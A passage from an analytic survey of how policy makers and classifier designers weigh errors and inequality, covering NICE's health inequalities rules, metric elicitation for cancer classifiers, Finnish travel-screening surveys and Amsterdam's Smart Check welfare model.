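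NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) summarises the objections. One respondent pointed out that a flexible threshold is itself an implicit weight. If a committee that would normally stop at £30,000 per QALY accepts £36,000 because a treatment helps deprived groups, it is valuing that treatment's QALYs 20% more highly. Others argued that the Atkinson function has a strong conceptual basis, and that NICE could adopt temporary weights while it commissioned better research, as it had done with the values it uses to score quality of life. But several respondents agreed with NICE, because of the range of the estimates or because weights would complicate evaluations.

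NICE replied that a committee's flexibility depends on the disease, the social group, the causes of the inequality and the quality of the evidence, so it is not a fixed weight. It also said that every evaluation needs quality-of-life values, whereas analyses of inequality are optional and can be done without weights. It doubted that more research would produce a single set of weights, and has not committed to funding such research.

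The range of estimates supports NICE's refusal to choose a single value. The screening decision reverses at an ε of 8, which is above some published estimates and below others. But the range is also a reason to show committees the results for several values, as McNamara and colleagues had recommended, so that they could see whether a decision depends on ε. The 2025 rule excludes that too. Most of the estimates imply that the poor should get some extra weight but differ on how much, and a committee that works without numbers must still settle on an amount.

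The review that NICE cites contains a better argument for caution. NICE reports that 11 of the 15 studies support a more equal distribution, two oppose it and two are inconclusive, but those are the review's counts for life expectancy. For lifetime health, which includes quality of life, McNamara and colleagues count eight studies in favour, two against and five with mixed results. Several studies suggest that people mind a gap less when it comes from worse health during life than when it comes from earlier death. A QALY treats the two as interchangeable, so a single weight on QALYs could misrepresent the public's views even if everyone agreed on its size.

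Companies have made little use of the new option. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, found only two evaluations in which a company had submitted such an analysis and a committee had considered it. The committee for pembrolizumab, a cervical cancer drug, criticised the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality, and indicated that it could take this into account when setting the acceptable cost. The committee for zanidatamab, a biliary tract cancer drug, concluded that the effect on inequality would be negligible, partly because so few people would be eligible. NICE considers the low number of analyses consistent with a rule meant for exceptional cases, and notes that companies need time to gather the data.

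### Inferring a welfare function from decisions

If decisions contain implicit weights, an analyst might be able to recover them without a survey. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how many past decisions this would take. They assume that the policy maker ranks policies by a weighted power mean of people's utilities:

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

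Each of the *d* people has a utility *u* and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights and healthy years as utilities, this is the Atkinson EDE with p = 1 − ε, so a lower *p* means stronger aversion to inequality. Values of *p* above 1 represent a preference for inequality.

Pardeshi and colleagues consider two learning tasks. In the first, the learner sees everyone's utilities under each policy and the welfare score the policy maker gives it. In the second, the learner sees pairs of policies and knows only which one the policy maker prefers. Real decisions look more like the second task. In the worked example, a policy maker who chooses B over A reveals an ε above 1.6 (equivalently, a *p* below −0.6). Further choices can narrow the range, as the seven survey choices do.

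The guarantees give a number of examples that is enough for the learned function to predict almost as well as the best power mean. If the learner knows each person's weight and sees scores, this number does not depend on *d*, the number of people the policies affect. If it sees comparisons instead, the number grows with the logarithm of *d*, so doubling the population adds only a fixed amount. If the learner must also discover the weights, the number grows slightly faster than *d*, whether it sees scores or comparisons. If a fraction ρ of the recorded comparisons are wrong at random, the required number rises in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so the learner needs four times as many examples when a quarter are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

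These results assume that the learner knows everyone's utility under every policy and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the cases to predict. The guarantees also apply to the best-fitting function, which may be hard to find. Pardeshi and colleagues offer a practical search method that works well in simulations, but they have not proved that it always succeeds. If the policy maker's real objective is not a power mean, even the best fit may be poor. For example, no power mean can represent levelling down.

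A function that predicts decisions well may also have the wrong *p*. Estimates of *p* varied more in simulations where the method learned from comparisons and the true *p* was −1.62 (an ε of 2.62) than in simulations where it learned from scores and the true *p* was 2.72. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing *p* affects the fit less when *p* is negative. Every ε above 1 corresponds to a negative *p*, so *p* may be hardest to recover for the policy makers who care most about inequality.

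The simulations used realistic utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved with a food charity, including donors, volunteers and recipients. But Pardeshi and colleagues chose the welfare function themselves and generated the judgments from it, so they have not yet recovered the values of a real decision maker. NICE would be a difficult first case because its committees have ruled on only two distributional analyses since the update. The method also assumes that one function lies behind every decision, whereas NICE defends flexible thresholds by arguing that the value of reducing inequality changes from one case to the next.

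## Comparing classifiers by their errors

Pardeshi and colleagues learn from decisions a policy maker has already made. A researcher who can choose the questions needs far fewer answers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) shows how to choose questions about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories.

A developer who trains a classifier to detect cancer needs a performance measure, a formula that scores the classifier's results. The default is often accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, but accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. In metric elicitation, a doctor sees the errors of pairs of classifiers and says which classifier in each pair is better. The answers reveal which measure the doctor is implicitly using.

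### The confusion matrix

Suppose a clinic examines 3,200 patients with suspicious lumps, half of whom have cancer. A classifier gives each patient a risk score, and the clinic orders a biopsy for everyone who scores at least 25%.

| | Biopsy | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1,500 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| No cancer | 900 false positives | 700 true negatives |

This table is a confusion matrix. It shows how many errors of each kind the clinic makes, but not who suffers them. Since 1,600 patients have cancer and 1,600 do not, the 100 missed cancers and 900 false alarms determine the other two numbers.

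The simplest measures are linear. They assign a fixed weight to each missed cancer and to each false alarm, so they are additive objectives. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which classifier scores best, because doubling both leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and are accurate, so that 30% of the patients who score 30% have cancer. With a threshold of t, the clinic misses 1,600t² cancers and raises 1,600(1 − t)² false alarms. At 25%, these are the 100 and 900 in the table.

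### Why a binary search works

We can plot every possible classifier as a point, with the number of cancers it detects on the horizontal axis and the number of healthy patients it spares a biopsy on the vertical axis. A perfect classifier would be in the top right corner, but no classifier can get there using these imperfect scores. A classifier that orders a biopsy for everyone is in the bottom right corner, and one that orders none is in the top left.

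The set of achievable points is convex, because the clinic can use each of two classifiers for a random half of the patients and end up, on average, halfway between their points. Classifiers that apply a threshold to the risk score form the set's upper edge, since a clinic with a fixed number of biopsies detects the most cancers by choosing the patients with the highest scores. If the scores vary continuously, this edge is a smooth curve with no straight segments.

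Under a linear measure, points with the same score lie on a straight line. If we slide that line towards higher scores, the last achievable point it touches is the best classifier. Because the edge of the achievable set is curved, each ratio of error weights has its own best point. Along the edge, the score rises steadily to that point and then falls, so a binary search can find it.

The best threshold also gives the ratio. For a patient whose risk is exactly at the threshold t, a biopsy has a chance t of detecting a cancer and a chance 1 − t of being a false alarm. At the best threshold, the expected harm of skipping this biopsy equals the expected harm of doing it, so a missed cancer must be (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. That is 3 times as bad at a threshold of 25% and 9 times as bad at 10%.

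### The search by hand

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, set out the search as follows.

1. Start with the range of thresholds from 0 to 100%.
2. Divide the range into four equal parts, and work out the confusion matrix at each of the five dividing points.
3. Ask the person to compare each point with the next, which takes four comparisons.
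4. Keep the half of the range that must contain the person's favourite threshold.
5. Repeat until the range is no wider than a chosen tolerance, ε, and take its midpoint as the answer.

A doctor may think a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm without ever having put this into numbers. The best threshold for this doctor is a 20% probability of cancer, where the odds against cancer are 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the doctor's answers are consistent, some of the comparisons between classifiers are redundant, and four are enough for three rounds.

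| Thresholds compared | Missed cancers and false alarms at the lower threshold | At the higher threshold | False alarms avoided per extra missed cancer | Doctor's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 100 and 900 | 400 and 400 | 1.7 | 25% | 0–50% |
| 12.5% and 25% | 25 and 1,225 | 100 and 900 | 4.3 | 25% | 12.5–50% |
| 25% and 37.5% | 100 and 900 | 225 and 625 | 2.2 | 25% | 12.5–37.5% |
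| 18.75% and 25% | 56 and 1,056 | 100 and 900 | 3.5 | 18.75% | 12.5–25% |

The doctor accepts the higher threshold only when it avoids more than four false alarms for each extra missed cancer. After four answers, the ratio must be between 3 and 7, and the midpoint of the range gives an estimate of 4.3.

Each round halves the range, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Five rounds, or at most 20 comparisons, narrow the range to about 3 percentage points, and ten rounds narrow it to 0.1. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. But a narrow range of thresholds can still leave a wide range of ratios. If the search ends with thresholds between 1.6% and 4.7%, a missed cancer could be from 20 to 63 times as bad as a false alarm.

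The proof assumes that the person can answer wrongly only when the two scores differ by less than some fixed amount. The error in the recovered weights then grows with the square root of that amount, because the score is nearly flat around its peak. For example, at four points per missed cancer and one per false alarm, the doctor's total is 1,280 at a threshold of 20% and 1,300 at 25%. A doctor who cannot notice a difference of 1.6% therefore cannot tell a ratio of 4 from a ratio of 3.

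Careless mistakes on easy questions violate the assumption. Suppose a doctor with a ratio of 19, whose best threshold is 5%, accidentally picks 50% over 25% in the first comparison. The search then never goes below 25% and ends with a ratio of 3 or less. The full set of four comparisons would reveal a contradiction, since this doctor also prefers a threshold of 0% over one of 25%. However, the 2019 procedure resolves such contradictions by assuming that the score rises with the threshold, so here it accepts the mistaken answer.

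The amount of data also matters, because with few patients the smooth edge becomes a series of steps. Hiranandani and colleagues express the two weights as an angle, which is 0° if only detected cancers count, 45° if both kinds of error are equally bad, and 90° if only spared biopsies count. They simulated the answers for 28 measures on records of 569 breast tumours. The search failed to recover 79% of the measures with a tolerance of about 1°, and 7% with a tolerance of about 6°.

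For a linear measure, a question about a single case could in principle replace the search. A doctor whose threshold for ordering a biopsy is a 20% risk of cancer has revealed, without seeing any totals, that they consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Showing people whole confusion matrices is worthwhile if they answer more reliably that way, or if their measure is not linear.

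### F1 and other ratios

Many developers use a measure called F1, which is not a sum over cases:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

With a threshold of 25%, the clinic's F1 is 3,000/(3,000 + 900 + 100) = 0.75. For a fixed number of patients with cancer, detecting one more cancer improves F1 by about 2/F1 − 1 times as much as avoiding one more false alarm. A missed cancer therefore counts 3 times as much as a false alarm when F1 is 0.5, 1.7 times as much when it is 0.75, and about equally when the classifier is nearly perfect. Because the weight of one patient's missed cancer depends on how the classifier treats everyone else, no fixed weight per case can reproduce it.

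A single search cannot identify a linear-fractional measure such as F1, which divides one weighted sum by another. In the clinic, F1 is highest at a threshold of about 38%, but so is a linear measure that counts a missed cancer as 1.6 false alarms, and the two rank other classifiers differently. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore add a second search for the worst classifier, and a computer combines the results without further questions. The second search would require a doctor to compare classifiers that do worse than chance, such as one that orders biopsies for low-risk patients but not for high-risk ones. So far only simulated respondents have answered these questions. In tests of six measures on a real dataset of 19,020 cases, two of the recovered measures ranked a different classifier best than the true measure did.

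F1 is not additive, but it still can't represent a preference for 20/20 over both 38/2 and 2/38, because the midpoint would have to score higher than both ends. With any linear-fractional measure, such as F1, a mixture of two classifiers that have the same score also has that score. For example, the clinic has an F1 of 0.75 at thresholds of 25% and 50%, and its F1 is still 0.75 if it uses each threshold for a random half of its patients.

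### Adding a penalty for gaps between groups

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend the method to people who care how errors fall on different groups. Respondents compare two classifiers by their error rates in each group, such as the share of patients with cancer whom each classifier misses. The researchers model a respondent's measure as a cost with two parts:

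cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted sum of overall error rates) + λ × (weighted sum of gaps between groups)

Each gap is an absolute difference, so its direction doesn't matter. In the screening office, all three systems have an overall wrong-refusal rate of 4%, but the gap between groups is zero under the 20/20 system and 7.2 percentage points under the other two. The 20/20 system is therefore the best for any λ above 0.

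The absolute differences put kinks in the measure, and a search for linear weights would fail if it crossed one. The method avoids them in three stages.

1. To find the weights on errors, they show only classifiers that have the same error rates in every group. The gaps are then zero, and the ordinary search works.
2. To find the weights on gaps, they assign one group a trivial classifier that gives everybody in it the same label. Its error rates are all 0 or 100%, so the other group's rates can only lie on one side of them. The direction of each gap is fixed, and the measure is linear again.
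3. To find λ, they use the fact that each guess at its value implies a best combination of error rates. They show the combinations that two guesses imply, and the respondent's choice guides a binary search over λ.

Suppose the office can choose between a system that wrongly refuses 25 people in group A and 15 in group B and one that wrongly refuses 25 in each. The first has an overall error rate of 4% and a gap of 2 points, while the second has an error rate of 5% and no gap. If both parts of the formula use weights of 1, the costs are 4(1 − λ) + 2λ and 5(1 − λ), which are equal when λ is 1/3. With a higher λ, the second system has the lower cost, although it helps nobody in group A and wrongly refuses ten more people in group B. Preferring it is levelling down, as in the English health survey. The cost depends only on the worse-treated group's error rate when λ is 1/3, as under Rawls's rule,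 and only on the overall error rate when λ is 0. One search over λ can therefore distinguish between several of the principles that divided people in the income and health studies, at least for two equally large groups and one kind of error.

Because the penalty is proportional to the gap, narrowing a gap from 8 points to 6 reduces the penalty as much as narrowing one from 2 points to 0. In *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2020) also allow penalties based on the squared gap, which make a gap of 8 points four times as bad as a gap of 4. They run the linear search in small neighbourhoods around several points, where the quadratic measure is almost linear, and reconstruct the measure from the slopes.

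Both extensions have been tried only on simulated respondents. In the 2020 study of absolute gaps, the recovered measures ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets almost exactly as the simulated respondents did, and did better than standard measures. Unlike simulated respondents, though, people get tired, and the procedure requires many comparisons. The number grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and even with two groups and two categories, Hiranandani and colleagues' procedure takes more than 500 comparisons at the precision they used. The second stage also relies on bizarre options, such as ordering a biopsy for every member of one group. People's reactions to these may reveal little about how they would weigh a gap of 2 points. Studies of housing and COVID-19 care policies also use pairwise comparisons, but of more realistic options.

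### Ten people and a cancer classifier

Ali and colleagues ran the first test of the basic search with people. The ten participants were aged 25 to 28, and half knew nothing about machine learning. They imagined that their doctor would use one of two computer systems to diagnose cancer. A web page showed each system's results for 100 patients as a flow chart and a bar chart, with an "I prefer this one" button under each system. After some practice questions, the participants made comparisons until the search reached a tolerance of 0.05. They then made 15 more comparisons between random pairs, without being told these were a test.

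The recovered ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31, and six of the ten participants had a ratio of 6 or 7. The recovered measures correctly predicted an average of 91% of each participant's 15 new choices, with a range of 73% to 100% across participants.

Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for judging this figure, but we can estimate one. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) reports that the researchers drew the test pairs at random from a circle in the middle of the achievable results. On the plot, the line between two such points is equally likely to run in any direction, so in about half of the pairs one system is better on both kinds of error. Any sensible measure predicts the choice in those pairs. Across all the pairs, the share on which two measures disagree is proportional to the angle between them, reaching 100% at 180°.

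A person with a ratio of 7 has an angle of about 8°. Plain accuracy, at 45°, would correctly predict about 80% of that person's choices, and the rule "pick the system that misses fewer cancers", at 0°, about 95%. Ratios of 7 and 31 would lead to different predictions for only about one pair in 30, so the test gives little support to any particular ratio. Pairs near the participant's own trade-off would have been a much harder test.

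Most participants said they had preferred the system with fewer missed cancers. They did not follow this rule strictly in the search, or their ratios would have reached the top of the scale. One participant explained that they stopped trying to reduce missed cancers when there were very many false alarms.

In interviews afterwards, all the participants agreed that missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two systems than to name a number. Ali and colleagues take this as support for their method. We would also expect this if the participants had no settled ratio and formed one as they answered. Repeating the search on another day would help distinguish these explanations. The participants seemed to take longer over close pairs, which fits the assumption about mistakes, but nobody timed them.

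Some participants also wanted to know more about the consequences, such as the side effects of treatment, the cost and distress of a false alarm, and the stage of the cancer, so their ratios must partly reflect guesses about them. Ten young, highly educated people also cannot show how the public weighs false alarms. Larger surveys have asked about this in travel screening and welfare checks.

### Whether people can read the figures

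This assumes that respondents understand what they are comparing. Confusion matrices are hard for non-experts because, as Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman explain in *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users*, people have to read them both by row and by column. In the clinic's table, 100 of the 1,600 patients with cancer did not get a biopsy, so the clinic misses 6.25% of cancers. But 100 of the 800 patients without a biopsy have cancer, so a patient who doesn't get a biopsy has a 12.5% chance of having it. Someone who confuses these two rates will misjudge how dangerous the classifier is.

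*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studied these difficulties by interviewing seven people and surveying 102. People struggled with terms such as "false positive" and did not know in which direction to read the table. The researchers then tested several alternatives on 483 people, using an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Replacing the technical terms with descriptions from the case, such as "labeled high risk but did not re-offend", significantly improved understanding. Flow charts helped people answer factual questions correctly more than the other diagrams did.

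Ali and colleagues built their display on these results, but their participants still had trouble. Many were uncomfortable when asked how likely a new patient with cancer was to be labelled low risk, possibly because the flow chart went from the label to the diagnosis and the question went from the diagnosis to the label. Some participants who knew about machine learning took "labelled as high risk" to mean the true diagnosis.

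Rounding can change the result even when people understand the display. Ali and colleagues rounded the numbers to 100 patients to make them easier to read. If the clinic did the same, the doctor's last comparison, between thresholds of 18.75% and 25%, would show 2 missed cancers and 33 false alarms against 3 and 28. The higher threshold would seem to avoid five false alarms for one extra missed cancer, but the true figure is 3.5. A doctor with a ratio of 4 would therefore switch to the higher threshold, and the estimate after that comparison would be 3 instead of 4.3. Hiranandani recommends showing results for 10,000 patients or more, which solves this problem but gives people larger numbers to compare.

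*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that display affects how people judge algorithms. The study asked 80 people online whether algorithms for predicting reoffending or loan repayment should use particular facts about a person. People who saw the data as a scatterplot were less likely to approve of using a fact than those who read a summary in words. The study was about an algorithm's inputs, so it does not show how much a display would shift the weights people put on errors.

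Showing people rates instead of counts could considerably change the preferences they appear to have. Some participants in the cancer study asked to see rates, such as the percentage of cancers missed. About 35% of the patients in that study's data had cancer, so among 100 patients one missed cancer adds 2.9 points to the rate of missed cancers, while one false alarm adds only 1.5 points to the rate of false alarms. A person who applied the same rule of thumb to both formats would appear to care about 1.9 times as much about missed cancers when shown rates as when shown counts. Running the search once with each format would test whether the format matters as much for classifiers as it did in DeKay and colleagues' flu experiment.

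## Asking the public about false alarms in travel screening and welfare checks

The ten people who compared cancer classifiers were willing to weigh one kind of error against another. People may be less willing when the police or a welfare office runs the classifier, because they can object to being screened at all. A survey of Finns about travel screening produced a numerical answer, but when Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about a welfare model, they told the city to stop the project.

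### False alarms among 200 passengers

EU law requires airlines to send booking data to national authorities, which use computers to look for terrorists and serious criminals. Such people are so rare that nearly everyone the system flags is innocent. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU. The system's actual accuracy is secret, so passengers cannot say whether they accept it.

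In April 2023, Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 people chosen to represent Finland's adult population. About half answered questions about flights and the rest about ferries. Each person read one vignette about a departure with 200 passengers. In one version, the system flags four of them. After examining their personal information, the police stop one from boarding as a genuine threat and dismiss the other three as false alarms. Those three travel as planned and never learn that the police looked into them. The researchers varied the number of genuine threats from 0 to 4 and the number of false alarms from 1 to 30, which makes 150 versions.

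Respondents then chose whether to prioritize identifying criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts about criminals. The researchers used the answers to make an estimate.

1. They assumed that each person has a limit, the number of false alarms beyond which privacy matters more to them.
2. They treated each answer as a range for that limit. If someone saw 10 false alarms and chose security, the limit was between 10 and 200. If they chose privacy, it was below 10.
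3. They assumed that the logarithms of people's limits follow a bell curve, which rules out negative limits.
4. They found the curve that made the recorded answers most probable. The figures in the table are its medians, so half of the people would have a higher limit and half a lower one.

| False alarms tolerated per 200 passengers | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 25.8 (12.9%) | 22.9 (11.4%) | 29.4 (14.7%) |
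| Sea travel | 22.1 (11.1%) | 19.4 (9.7%) | 24.9 (12.5%) |

The gap between air and sea travel is modest but statistically significant (p = 0.03). Wernick and colleagues suggest that people are used to surveillance at airports and resist its spread to ferries.

The figures are less reliable than the gap, because the researchers never asked respondents whether the number of false alarms was too high. Someone who always puts security first could answer without looking at the number. Suppose three-quarters of respondents did that, and the rest always put privacy first. By a rough calculation, the same method would still give a limit of about 25, because it has to place everyone's limit between 0 and 200. The researchers do not report whether fewer people chose security after seeing 30 false alarms than after seeing 3, which would be a simple check. They do report that the number of criminals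 caught made no difference (p = 0.42), which is odd if people were weighing false alarms against criminals caught.

Respondents also saw only a single departure, and people who accept 26 false alarms on one plane might not accept the same rate across the whole system. Wernick and colleagues calculate that flagging passengers at about the tolerated rate would require some 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU. That is about 50 million a year, a hundred times the 500,000 false alarms in the estimate they cite.

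The vignette also made false alarms seem minor, since the innocent passengers missed nothing and never found out. Wernick and colleagues add that Finns have unusually high trust in the police, and that respondents may have assumed false alarms happen to other people. Respondents also weren't told how many more criminals the police would catch by tolerating more false alarms. Unlike the comparisons of cancer classifiers, the survey therefore cannot show how many more errors of one kind people would accept to avoid one of the other.

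### Trade-offs in four settings

The Finnish survey varied only the means of transport, whereas Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, compared settings that differ much more. They assigned each of 777 people in the United States to consider one of four automated systems, which assessed prisoners, job applicants, mortgage applicants or insurance customers. Participants made choices that involved trade-offs among accuracy, fairness, privacy and protection from tampering.

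Each trade-off had four options. In hiring, for example, they ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but otherwise estimated people's chances correctly to one that did not favour brunettes but was highly inaccurate. The researchers used hair colour so that participants would not bring in their views about real disadvantaged groups.

| Share choosing | Prison sentencing | Hiring | Mortgages | Insurance |
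|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 80% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy over security | 60% | 72% | 74% | 68% |
| Security over fairness | 60% | 49% | 67% | 55% |
| Fairness over hiding how many women are in the data | 73% | 67% | 43% | 44% |

Only the choice between fairness and privacy differed significantly between settings. Most people put fairness first in sentencing and hiring, and privacy first in mortgages and insurance. The same reversal appeared when the leak would reveal whether the data included a particular person with a sensitive characteristic. That comparison is harder to interpret because the characteristic also differed. In hiring, the characteristic was a criminal record, which some participants thought an employer should know about, and in insurance it was a mental health problem.

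Overall, participants preferred accuracy to fairness in all four settings, but the wording may have contributed to this. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. Bosri and colleagues point out that the consequences are much the same, since an employer who favours brunettes turns other people away.

The researchers had also removed the "no preference" option after a pilot, to encourage people to choose. Before the trade-off questions, only 33% of the sentencing group had rated automated decisions as acceptable, and no group reached 50%. But the trade-off questions offered only automated systems, so a participant who picked the accurate but biased sentencing system may have wanted a judge to decide instead.

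### Who Smart Check wrongly flagged

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's first review. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those they did.

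The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It had learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but other facts can correlate with them. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, an employee would check each flag before an investigation began.

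Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and sent tests for the city to run on the real data. The results for the original model depend heavily on the choice of fairness measure. Here "blameless" means that the application did not warrant an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
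| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be wrong.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally. Officials rejected another measure, the share of flagged applicants who were blameless, because they thought it measured efficiency instead of harm to vulnerable groups. The 20/20 screening office is fair by the measure the city chose, because it wrongly refuses 4% of each group.

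Meeting the city's standard could still leave blameless people with unequal risks of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were blameless, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 137 per 1,000 applicants, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. If the model had also caught as many real errors as before, 28% of flagged non-Dutch applicants would have been blameless, against 40% of flagged Dutch applicants, a gap nearly twice as wide as the original one.

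The difference in blameless applicants is uncertain, because the labels came from city staff. If the staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the supposed errors were not errors.

Surveys can help with the choice of measure. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Galen Harrison and others in which people preferred bail algorithms that equalised the share of blameless people flagged across groups. Amsterdam did not choose that measure, although people might judge welfare checks differently from bail. In their own experiments with 1,193 people, Lima and colleagues found broad approval for algorithms that treat groups equally, whatever the participants' politics, but "equally" can refer to any row of the table.

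### Reweighting and the live pilot

When the city tested the original model on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

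To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not warranted one, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

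The city's reweighting corrected only for nationality, and other gaps grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened that gap. The reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flagged applicants who were blameless.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications.

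Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged a tenth of them. A 22% difference would then mean about 72 men and 88 women wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also describes the model's performance more favourably than Lighthouse Reports does, reporting fewer false positives and better results than the old method.

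In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Staff had wanted to test for about another year. The project had already cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers, who still had biases that nobody had corrected.

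### Benefit recipients who rejected the question

Before the tests, the city had consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In autumn 2021, staff presented the model, explained its variables and answered questions, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

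The Council gave three main reasons. It thought variables such as age were discriminatory. It objected that the city was using people's data without transparency or democratic control. And since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it called the use of personal data to find them "disproportionate".

The city removed age and some other variables and continued developing the model. openresearch.amsterdam describes the consultation as crucial to the model's development, and it did change which variables the model used. But the Council had not asked for a better model. Its objection about proportionality would apply even if Smart Check made equal mistakes in every group, because the model processed the data of all applicants, including those it never flagged. None of the four fairness measures includes that burden on applicants.

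Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, and told reporters there was "too much emotion" in the group. Anke van der Vliet, a Council member, said the group had distrusted the project from the start. She also accepted that the caseworkers discriminated, and said the Council had always maintained this. According to the Pulitzer Center, she and other advocates wanted the city to address other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and officials who distrusted claimants.

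### Preferences over a fixed menu

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) explain why people might reject a question instead of answering it. They studied San Francisco, where families rank schools and an algorithm assigns places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. The district adopted this system in 2011, partly to make classrooms more diverse, and voted in 2018 to redesign it because schools were still segregated. Robertson and Salehi criticise three assumptions behind such systems.

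- The first is that people have fixed preferences over the available options. Families could choose among 72 elementary schools, and those with time to spare went on tours and consulted their friends, so their rankings reflected their social circles.
- The second is that the rankings contain everything relevant about what families value. A family without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus goes to a better one. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but a ranking of existing schools has no place for that request.
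- The third is that combining the rankings gives the best result for the group. Even if every child had gone to their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

They conclude that ranking a fixed set of options gives people an "insufficient and unequal" voice. It is unequal because people can express more through a ranking when the existing options suit them.

Outcome-level elicitation answers the criticism about combining rankings, because people who see the results of whole policies can object to segregation directly. Robertson and Salehi describe a similar case from 2014, when a doctoral student showed San Francisco's officials simulations of a proposal to give local students higher priority. The simulations predicted less equitable access to education, and the officials rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi also accept that preferences are a useful signal,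 and suggest letting families weigh the features of schools, comment on the algorithm's rules and discuss the goals together.

The criticism of fixed menus applies as much to policies as to schools, because somebody has to choose which policies people see. One reply is that the menu can include not building the system. For example, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the United States and Britain whether an AI program or a public servant should decide welfare claims. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

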